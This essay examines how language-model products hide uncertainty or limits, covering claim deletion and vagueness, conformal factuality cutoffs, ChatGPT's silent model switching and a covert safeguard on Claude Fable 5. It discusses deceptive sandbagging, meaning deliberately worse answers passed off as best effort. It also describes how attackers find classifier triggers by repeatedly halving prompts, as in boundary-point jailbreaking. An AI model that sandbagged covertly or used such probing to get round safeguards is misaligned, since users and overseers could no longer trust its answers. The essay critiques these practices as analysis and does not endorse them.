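The best argument for removing or blurring doubtful claims comes from ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice wrote in 1975 that cooperative speakers follow a maxim of quality and don't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, apply this to language models. On their view, a system that prints a claim it has reason to doubt breaks the maxim even if it colours the claim orange. Some of the programmers who tested highlighted code made the same complaint. Deleting a doubtful claim also prevents it from misleading people who see it without its label, as can happen when someone copies a sentence into an email. Every answer omits most of what the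 model could have written, so it is hard to see why the reader is owed a notice about a doubtful claim that only ever existed in a private draft.

Grice's maxim of quantity is to say as much as the conversation requires, and listeners rely on speakers to follow it. The harm from deleting a doubtful claim therefore depends on what readers will conclude from its absence. A doctor who asks about a drug's dangers and gets a list that doesn't mention the liver will conclude that the drug is safe for the liver. If the system deleted a doubtful sentence about liver damage, it has created a false belief without printing anything false.

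### Choosing a cutoff

Few claims are beyond all doubt, so a system that deletes doubtful claims needs a rule for where to stop. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, base their rule on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses checked examples to set an error rate in advance.

In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then split it into short, separate claims. To score a claim, the researchers sampled five more answers and had GPT-4 count how often they supported it. They had also checked every claim in a set of *n* earlier answers by hand. For each checked answer, the method finds the score of its highest-scoring false claim, since any cutoff above that score would have removed all the false claims. It then sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k* as the cutoff:

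$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here α is the share of answers that may still contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a developer has nine checked answers and accepts errors in 20% of new ones. The highest-scoring false claims in the nine answers have scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.85. Since *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is 0.62, and the system keeps only claims that score higher. It then receives a question about sotorasib:

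| Claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a cancer drug | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Patients take it by mouth | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| It can damage the liver | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| It targets KRAS G12D | 0.30 | No | No |

A model merges the remaining claims into "Sotorasib is a cancer drug that patients take by mouth."

The reasoning behind the cutoff is short. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine checked ones, the score of its worst false claim is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cutoff, so the system deletes every false claim. In general,

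$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

provided that the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the average share of answers with no false claims, taken over many questions and many possible sets of checked examples. It does not apply to any particular answer or kind of question. If nine questions in ten concern famous people, a system can meet a 90% target by getting 95% of its answers about famous people entirely right and only 45% of its answers about everyone else.

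It also does not cover omissions. The answer about sotorasib counts as a success even though it no longer includes the warning about the liver, and an empty answer would also count as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three collections. For biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps produced a similar gain. Biographies require more deletion because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If an answer has ten independent claims, each has to be right about 98% of the time for 80% of answers to be entirely correct.

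The results also depend on which examples the developer happens to check. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their prompts in half, setting the cutoff on one half and testing it on the other, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation must come from testing on only 25 answers. Still, a company that sets its cutoff once from a small sample may not get the share of correct answers it aimed for.

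The guarantee can also fail when the new questions, or the system that answers them, differ from the checked examples. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) applied cutoffs based on Mohri and Hashimoto's claims to answers from a different model, Qwen3-4B, and concluded that the filtering is not robust to such a change. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applied a related method to the steps of a model's reasoning. A cutoff set on arithmetic problems, with a target of 5% errors, let through 14.8% errors on the school math problems in GSM8K.

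Even a change in how a model is served can break the guarantee that conformal prediction offers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a version of the method that returns a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. On one collection of questions, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight models, when the temperature and the numerical compression of the model were the same in calibration and in use. The average fell to 63.9% when these settings differed, and to 50.8% for the worst mismatches. The drop was much smaller on some other collections. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar failure when models were put under pressure to conform that was absent during calibration. Recalibrating under the same pressure restored the 90% rate, but developers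 can only recalibrate for a change they know about. If a provider alters a model without telling its customers, they may go on quoting a guarantee that no longer holds.

### Gaps that readers can't see

Mohri and Hashimoto's prompts for merging the remaining claims don't include an instruction to mention that others were deleted. The output includes an admission of ignorance only if no claims remain. GPT-4 described Luis Guillermo Rivera as a Colombian high jumper, but the system deleted every claim about him and recommended a search engine. If one claim had remained, the reader would have received a one-sentence biography with no mention of the deletions.

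One of their examples shows that removing claims can mislead even when everything left is true. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four men of that name and wrote that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The altered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. A user who wanted the American football player would get a biography of the wrong man, with no hint that others share the name. Google Translate used to choose one reading without saying so in a similar way when it produced "he is a doctor".

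Sometimes the remaining text still refers to the deleted claim. GPT-4 wrote that the Indian para-athlete Sharad Kumar had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The altered version omits the polio but still reads "despite his condition", without naming one.

Removing a doubtful claim works much better in an example from algebra. GPT-4 had to evaluate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where *i* is the square root of −1, and wrongly simplified the middle term to *i* (it is −*i*). With that step removed, the answer ends at $i + i^{-25} + i$, and a reader can see which part is unfinished and complete it. Readers of a biography can't see where a claim is missing, so the gaps need to be marked.

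### IBM's experiment

Do and Geyer, who work at IBM, tested deletion and vagueness on 148 of the company's employees in 22 countries. Each participant did four tasks, playing a journalist writing about a little-known person with the help of a biography from ChatGPT. The biographies averaged 34 factual claims, of which human checkers had marked 43% as wrong. Participants could open the person's Wikipedia page, which they were to treat as accurate. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and rated the biography. At the end they rated the system.

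Each participant saw one of five designs throughout:

| Design | Sample | People |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 | 27 |
| Transparent | The same words, with the false part in orange | 29 |
| Attention | The same words, with the true part in blue | 30 |
| Opaque | He studied architecture [..] | 33 |
| Ambiguity | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s | 29 |

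The ratings in the next table run from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Baseline | Transparent | Attention | Opaque | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87* | 3.87* |
| Willingness to use it | 2.26 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Correctness of the biography | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77* | 3.78* |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Coherence | 3.97 | 3.77 | 4.20 | 3.70 | 4.00 |
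| "I understood what the answers were based on" | 4.04 | 3.59 | 3.57 | 3.85 | 4.03 |
| "I understood when the answers might be wrong" | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.97 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86%† | 90%† |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

An asterisk marks a value significantly higher than in the baseline, transparent and attention groups. A dagger marks a value significantly higher than in the transparent group only. The differences in the other rows are not significant, nor are those in relevance and conciseness.

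Do and Geyer conclude that deletion and vagueness raise trust while maintaining perceived quality and transparency. The increase in trust is clear. The evidence that quality and transparency were maintained is weaker, because a study with about thirty people per group could easily have missed a real difference. The opaque group gave the lowest ratings for completeness, and the ambiguity group felt least able to tell when the system might be wrong, as one would expect if hiding doubt has drawbacks. Do and Geyer also conclude that both designs calibrated trust better than the baseline did, but neither was significantly better than the baseline on judging statements, which was their measure of calibration.

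### Why trust rose

The simplest explanation is that the altered biographies were more accurate. The researchers compared text in which 43% of the claims were false with text from which they had removed every false claim. Readers who could check Wikipedia ought to trust the second text more, and presumably would have even if a better model had written it without needing any claims removed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hiding doubt from the effect of removing errors. People's trust also does not always match the quality of what they read, as *Trust Me on This* (2026) found in a user study of answers based on retrieved documents.

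In a real product, readers' trust would more often exceed the text's accuracy. Human checkers decided which claims were false in this experiment, but a company would have to use an automatic detector. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. It would delete 12 of the about 15 false claims in an average biography, and about four of the 19 true ones. The reader would get 18 claims, three of them false, in a text that looks as clean as the ones readers trusted more in the experiment. With highlighting, the reader would still have the four true claims and could check them. Do and Geyer acknowledge that they assumed accurate detection, and warn against applying the results to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

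In the experiment, every claim highlighted in orange was false and every other claim was true. Yet people who saw the highlights judged only 66% of statements correctly, no better than people with plain text. Even accurate labels are of little use if readers don't understand or believe them. The fault may lie in the design and not in highlighting in general, because *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase had a colour.

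Readers of the opaque and ambiguity versions had an easier task because the false statements they had to judge came from claims that were no longer in their text. They could reject any statement they didn't find there. If the detector made errors, doing this would lead them to reject true statements that the system had deleted by mistake.

### A mark for missing text

Readers could see that text had been deleted, although the paper presents deletion as a way of hiding content. Before the experiment, Do and Geyer interviewed six people about three ways of deleting text: leaving no trace, inserting "[text removed due to uncertainty]", and inserting "[..]". Most preferred "[..]" because they wanted to know about the deletion without being distracted by it.

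The final study kept the mark, which appears in the sample answer. Do and Geyer note that readers might have used the number of marks to estimate how much of a biography was wrong. In discussing the results, they also write that the opaque group knew about the removals. Deletions were therefore labelled, and only the vague version changed the text without telling readers.

Deleting doubtful claims and marking the deletions earned the same average trust score, 3.87, as making the claims vaguer without telling users, so there is no sign that the marks reduced trust. The experiment did not include unmarked deletion, so a company can't cite it to justify deleting claims without telling users.

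The "[..]" label doesn't show why the text is missing, and a reader could mistake it for the dots in a shortened quotation. A better label might be "two claims about his early life omitted as doubtful". Do and Geyer suggest letting readers see the hidden text by moving the mouse over the answer. Software could receive the deleted claims and their scores in a separate field.

### How vagueness alters an answer

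A vaguer claim can keep the part the model is sure of. The ten sampled answers about sotorasib's target disagreed about the mutation, but all ten named KRAS. Every sample supports the sentence "It targets a mutated form of KRAS", which is true. Conformal factuality allows such vaguer claims in theory, because a correct specific answer always implies the vaguer one, but Mohri and Hashimoto's own system only deletes claims. The vaguer sentence still won't help a doctor whose patient has the G12D mutation, because the drug is for G12C.

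Making an answer vaguer doesn't help if the model's candidate answers have nothing in common. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. No season covers all three guesses, so the model could only honestly have said that it didn't know.

A vague claim can also be false. The extended version of *Hide or Highlight* (2025) lists the patterns the researchers used when they corrected the model's vague sentences by hand. "In New York" becomes "in the US", which is true if the right city is Boston but false if it is Toronto. "In 2004" becomes "around 2004", which is still wrong if the event took place in 1994. Another pattern, "it is believed", implies that somebody holds the belief. One prompt the researchers tried but didn't choose includes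 an example in which the original sentence says a senator discussed foreign policy during his campaign and in a victory speech. The rewritten sentence says he "often" discussed it, which the original doesn't support.

The list also includes "probably", a hedge that labels a claim as doubtful. The other patterns are harder to notice. From "He probably moved to Paris in 1950", readers can see that they should check the claim and which details to check, whereas "He moved to another country in the 1950s" looks as if the writer chose to be brief. Software may even restore the year that the system removed, since a program that looks for a four-digit year will read "the 1950s" as 1950.

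### When to answer at all

A system that says "I don't know" withholds its whole answer and tells the reader so. Kalai and colleagues, three of them affiliated with OpenAI, argue that models say this too rarely because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its doubts.

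They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75 a mistake costs three points, so answering is worth 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. One sentence also has the model abstain above the target when it should be below.) With *t* at zero, mistakes cost nothing and guessing always pays, as in most existing tests.

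The contract company's threshold of 0.96 follows the same rule, with a penalty of 24 points for a mistake.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence target *t*, partly because no single model can be best at every target if the target is not stated. The case for stating the target is at least as strong in a product. Suppose a calibrated model receives 100 questions, 20 each at confidence levels of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

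| Target *t* | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 5 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 40 |

A reader who sees only the replies can't tell which row applies. The model would have been right on 30% of the questions it declined at a target of 0.5, and on half of those it declined at 0.9. "I don't know" can therefore mean that the model has little idea, or that it has a good candidate that fell short of the operator's target. A historian looking for a lead to check in an archive would accept an answer with a 60% chance of being right, while a pharmacist might reject one at 90%. If the operator sets *t* without telling them, the historian never learns there was a lead, and the pharmacist may act on an answer she would have rejected.

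Claim-by-claim deletion makes this worse, because the system applies a hidden cutoff to every sentence and removes those that fall short without even leaving an "I don't know" in their place. The reader can't tell whether doubt is the reason an answer is thin, because an answer from a model that lacked the details looks the same as one the operator deliberately weakened.

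## Hidden limits on answers: Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT's model switching

Operators also limit answers for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. ChatGPT switched models for individual messages, often emotional ones, without displaying a notice.

OpenAI had announced the plan earlier that month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. It chose reasoning models because, it said, they apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them. After the complaints began, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that OpenAI was testing the system,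 that it routed each message separately, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Many of those who complained were paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, and they objected that OpenAI had overridden their choice without telling them. OpenAI's reason may justify the switch, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't tell users. A line naming the model would disclose the switch without announcing that the system had detected distress, which could make matters worse. A label that appears only on request helps only users who already suspect a switch, and someone who has picked GPT-4o from a menu has little reason to ask which model is answering.

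Outsiders can test whether an interface serves the model it names if they have a trusted copy of that model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to both and compare the answers. If the two sets differ more than two sets from the trusted copy normally would, the interface is probably serving something else. They found such differences in 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Numerical compression can also cause a difference, so a difference doesn't prove that a service has substituted a cheaper model. The method is of little use for closed models, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. It can also easily miss rare alterations. If an operator alters 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

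### A fourth safeguard

The 0.03% figure is Anthropic's estimate for a hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

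Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card, not in the launch post. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that prepare a large model's training data, spreading training across many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in ways users could not see.

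Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit itself. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also argued that its existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models, set out in its terms of service, is least effective against those most willing to break it.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the affected ones would have at least 30% of their requests weakened. If the affected organisations sent ten times the average, the share would still be at least 3%. The limit could therefore be a serious obstacle for a few customers even if its effect on Anthropic's customers as a whole is negligible. Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse the weakened answers would be.

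### How to weaken an answer without refusing it

The passage names three possible methods. The first is prompt modification, in which the operator changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep to general advice. The second is a steering vector, a pattern of numbers *v* that the operator adds to the model's internal activations *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The constant α sets the strength of the push. Kumaran used a similar technique on Gemma 4 to make it withhold more answers.

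The third method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters. A common form leaves a large table of parameters *W* as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An operator can store such an addition in little space and apply it only to flagged requests.

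All three methods act before the model computes its token probabilities, so logprobs would describe the weakened model. That model may give its poor answer a probability of 0.99. Asking the same question ten times would produce ten weakened answers, which may well agree. Shading doubtful words or measuring semantic entropy would therefore not reveal the limit.

The model's private reasoning might contain some evidence of the safeguard. The model welfare section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. The launched version did not increase Anthropic's measures of apparent distress. Users see only a summary of Fable 5's reasoning, so they could easily miss such evidence.

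### What the press got wrong

Several news reports misdescribed the safeguard. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that its documentation didn't disclose this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also wrote that the program would default to a less capable model. But the original passage states that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of the system card, although a customer who read only the launch post would have missed it.

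The same passage resolves two other points on which accounts differ. It contrasts the hidden safeguard with the visible ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The hidden safeguard was therefore triggered by AI development, not distillation, and the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks were already visible at launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, correctly reported that these fallbacks were visible. AI development and distillation are easy to confuse because both involve Anthropic's competitors. A company that distils Fable 5 collects its answers to use as training data, whereas a company developing its own model might ask Fable 5 to debug the training software.

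Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a changelog. The current card describes the first version only in the welfare section.

### Two complaints and a quick reversal

Critics objected that Anthropic was keeping its best public model from some AI researchers and not telling them when it did so. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, told his followers that losing access in an underhand way was "appalling", according to Goldman. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, increasing the imbalance of power. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hold back academic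 research.

Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible, if frustrating, filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too.

Anthropic adopted that approach the day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that its API would return a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that one purpose of the restriction was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

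The change addressed only the second complaint. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, still wanted unrestricted access but noted that he could now test Fable 5 in his own work and know whether it was restricting him.

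### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic defended the secrecy by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose one sentence in a prompt of 1,000 sentences triggers the classifier. An attacker can submit half the prompt, see whether Opus 4.8 answers, and keep halving the part that contains the trigger. About ten requests will find the sentence, which the attacker can then reword until the request gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that automates this kind of search using only whether each prompt was flagged.

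With a hidden limit, the attacker needs many more runs for each step. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes a task 80% of the time and the limit reduces this to 60%. The attacker learns almost nothing from a single failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the attacker would need to run each of two versions of the prompt about 80 times.

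The second part of the argument is that a hidden classifier can be narrower. A visible one has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden topic, because attackers will look for requests just outside its boundary. Anthropic claimed, in an explanation that *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes at length, that hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests until it could improve the classifiers. On this view, most AI researchers were better off under the hidden limit, because it was less likely to affect their work.

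The argument about probing is sound, but it applies equally to cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic chose visible fallback from the start. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but doesn't solve it. Perhaps AI developers use Claude so heavily that a broad filter on their work would harm Anthropic more than one on biology. If so, Anthropic chose secrecy as much for convenience as because of the danger of the requests.

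### A failed idea or a weakened answer

The main reply to Anthropic is that a researcher could no longer tell why something had failed. Suppose she has an idea for dividing a training job among several chips, and the code Fable 5 writes for it runs slower than the old method. The idea may be bad, the code may contain an ordinary mistake, or her prompt may have been unclear. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic might also have weakened the answer, and she might abandon a good idea as a result.

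*Fable 5 Considered Harmful* compares the effects of a classifier's mistakes in the two systems. A researcher whose harmless request is visibly blocked can find another way to do the work, but if the answer is silently weakened, she is likely to blame her own prompt or data. Such mistakes seem likely because code for training a small model on several chips can look much like code for training a large one.

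The attacker's success rates also show how far a hidden limit can spread doubt. Suppose the researcher sends 1,000 requests and Anthropic weakens 30 of them:

| Requests | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 20% | 194 |
| Weakened | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 206 |

About six of the 12 weakened requests that failed would have failed anyway, so the limit caused only about six of the 206 failures. But the researcher can't tell which six, so she has some reason to doubt all 206. If the fallback were visible, she would know which 30 requests to repeat with another model.

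She could test whether the limit applied to a particular task, but she would need roughly as many runs as the attacker. A state-backed laboratory can do 160 runs more easily than a doctoral student can. Hiding the limit might still have slowed such a laboratory, because someone who has never seen Fable 5 at full strength on a task may not know what to compare its answer with. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes this point in reply to another who expected China to detect the limit within hours. Neither offers evidence, and the hidden version was withdrawn too soon to provide any.

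Researchers whose requests Anthropic never weakened could also come to doubt the answers they got. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that if people worry about 3% of queries, a hidden limit on 0.03% does more harm than a visible one on 0.3%. Those figures are illustrative, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its writer's friends who worked on AI safety could not tell whether the limit would affect them and were very hesitant to use Fable 5.

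A hidden limit also keeps users from reporting mistaken flags to the operator. After the change, one commenter was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Fable 5 handed the task to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and could search it for mistaken flags, but it often can't know what a customer was trying to do.

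Together, these problems make Anthropic's reversal the right decision, even though visible fallback affects more requests. A researcher whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 gets a somewhat worse answer, but she still knows which model she tested.

### Visible fallback and what it costs

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the most recent Opus model now answers a flagged request, and the user sees that model's name. The main API instead blocks the request by default and returns a refusal, usually with a category. Developers can send the request to another model themselves or have Anthropic's server do so automatically. Users who think a flag was a mistake can report it through the apps, and API customers can use an appeal form.

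The cost in quality is hard to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If those trials account for the whole gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, each lost about 18 points on average, far more than the 5.3 points that separate Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 overall. Switching models partway through a task may itself lower scores, or the safeguards may trigger mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 has a large advantage. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since each model had only 445 trials. The fallback rate was more than four times Anthropic's upper bound of 5% of sessions for ordinary use, so customers have reason to measure the rate for their own kind of work.

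Fallback can also be expensive, because a new model normally has to process the whole conversation again, and storing the result for reuse adds to the price. If Opus 4.8 charges $5 per million input tokens, half of Fable 5's price, processing and briefly storing a 100,000-token conversation would normally cost about 63 cents. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic instead charges as if Opus 4.8 had already stored the conversation, which reduces the cost to 5 cents. Anthropic also doesn't charge for the input to Fable 5 if the classifier blocks the request before any output appears.

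Developers who handle the fallback themselves have to claim the discount with a token from the refusal. The token is valid for five minutes, and the instructions and messages must exactly match those in the blocked request.

### Reading the notice in code

A blocked API request returns status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only this code could treat a refusal as a finished answer. The program also needs to check the stop_reason field, which will contain "refusal". A second field, stop_details, can give the category and an explanation, but it may be empty, so Bricken and colleagues advise developers to use it only for information.

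Their guide lists three categories: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It dates from launch day, before Anthropic made the limit on AI development visible. A program that recognises only those three should treat any other category as an ordinary refusal, or it may fail when Anthropic adds another.

If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response names the model that answered. It can also contain a marker at the point where the switch happened, but the marker doesn't appear in every case:

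| What happened | Marker for the switch? | Other model in the usage record? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 was blocked and Opus 4.8 returned a complete answer | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 was blocked partway through a streamed answer | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 was blocked before a streamed answer began | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 took a later message because of an earlier block | No | Yes |

The usage record lists each model that worked on a request in a field called usage.iterations, which Bricken and colleagues recommend as the definitive check. Suppose a company builds a legal assistant on Fable 5 and shows a notice only when the switch marker appears. Lawyers using the assistant would see a notice when the model first switched, but not when Opus 4.8 answered their next question. Anthropic would have disclosed the second switch to the company in the usage record, but the company's software would not have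 shown it to the lawyers.

Developers also have to turn on automatic fallback for each request. A "try again" button often builds its own request, so it may return a refusal where the original request would have switched models. When several copies of the model work on one task, only the copy that triggers the classifier changes to Opus 4.8. Their combined report can therefore contain work from two models, and a label naming only one would be wrong for part of it.

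Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September. According to its *System Card* (2026), it also has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so developers still have to plan for requests that the main model won't answer.

### The companies' written rules

Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The constitution allows Claude to decline all or part of a task, and Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons. But Claude is supposed to be open about declining, and must not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best, which is known as deceptive sandbagging.

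The hidden safeguard had much the same effect on the user. Fable 5 gave an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, and nothing distinguished it from the model's best work. A model that did this on its own initiative would have broken the rule.

Anthropic's conduct was at odds with the purpose of the constitution's rule, which exists so that users can take an answer as an honest attempt. They can't do that if the operator secretly weakens the model. Anthropic has a partial defence in that Claude didn't break its constitution. The constitution sets rules for the model, and the company had altered the model from outside. A model under a steering vector may still be making as much effort as it can. Anthropic had also published the policy, though not prominently.

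*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out a related tension in the system card. Anthropic lists undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers among the risks from a misaligned model. The hidden safeguard was meant to make the model less useful to such developers. A company can reasonably refuse to help its rivals while worrying that its model might harm them without permission, but the two could look the same to the rivals. The original card had a footnote in this part about the alignment of models with the safeguard, which Anthropic removed as no longer relevant after the reversal.

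OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It forbids the assistant from misleading users, either with false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding, but allows it to keep some instructions confidential. If applied to OpenAI's own conduct, the rule against misleading omissions counts against ChatGPT's silent model switching. Someone who has selected GPT-4o will assume that GPT-4o wrote the reply, and many of the people who complained clearly cared which model they were using.

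OpenAI's case is less serious than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI switched models to one it expected to handle the conversation better. Anthropic intended its weakened answers to be less useful. A user could still disagree with OpenAI about which reply was better. OpenAI also has the same formal defence as Anthropic, because the Model Spec governs the assistant's behaviour and not the company's choice of model.

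### Hiding the reason and hiding the limit

The constitution separates two things that an operator might keep from a user: the reason for a limit, and the fact that a particular answer was limited. The cases differ on both:

| Case | Could users tell that an answer was affected? | Could they learn why? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Only by asking which model was active | Only from a general announcement |
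| Fable 5 and AI development, at launch | No | Only from the system card |
| Fable 5, visible fallback in the apps | Yes | Anthropic publishes the covered topics |
| Fable 5, blocked API request | Yes | Usually, from the category |

An operator can have good reasons not to explain why it switched models. An exact explanation of what triggered a biology classifier would help someone evade it, and a message about suspected distress could embarrass a user if a colleague sees the screen. Withholding the explanation does limited harm if users know that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, because they can still check it, rephrase the question or use another service.

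Knowing that an answer was limited is different, because without that knowledge the user has no reason to do any of those things. A general warning that some answers may be weakened is a poor substitute, because it makes every disappointing answer suspect without identifying the ones that need checking.

Keeping the reason secret doesn't fully prevent probing, since an attacker can still learn from a bare notice whether a request was flagged. Delaying the notice might help more. At the end of each day, Anthropic could tell an organisation which of its requests had been limited, using the records it already keeps for 30 days. An attacker who needed ten rounds of halving would then need ten days, unless he tested many versions at once, and a researcher could still return to the affected work before abandoning her idea. But she might have spent a day building on a weakened answer, and a user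 with an urgent task would learn about the limit too late.
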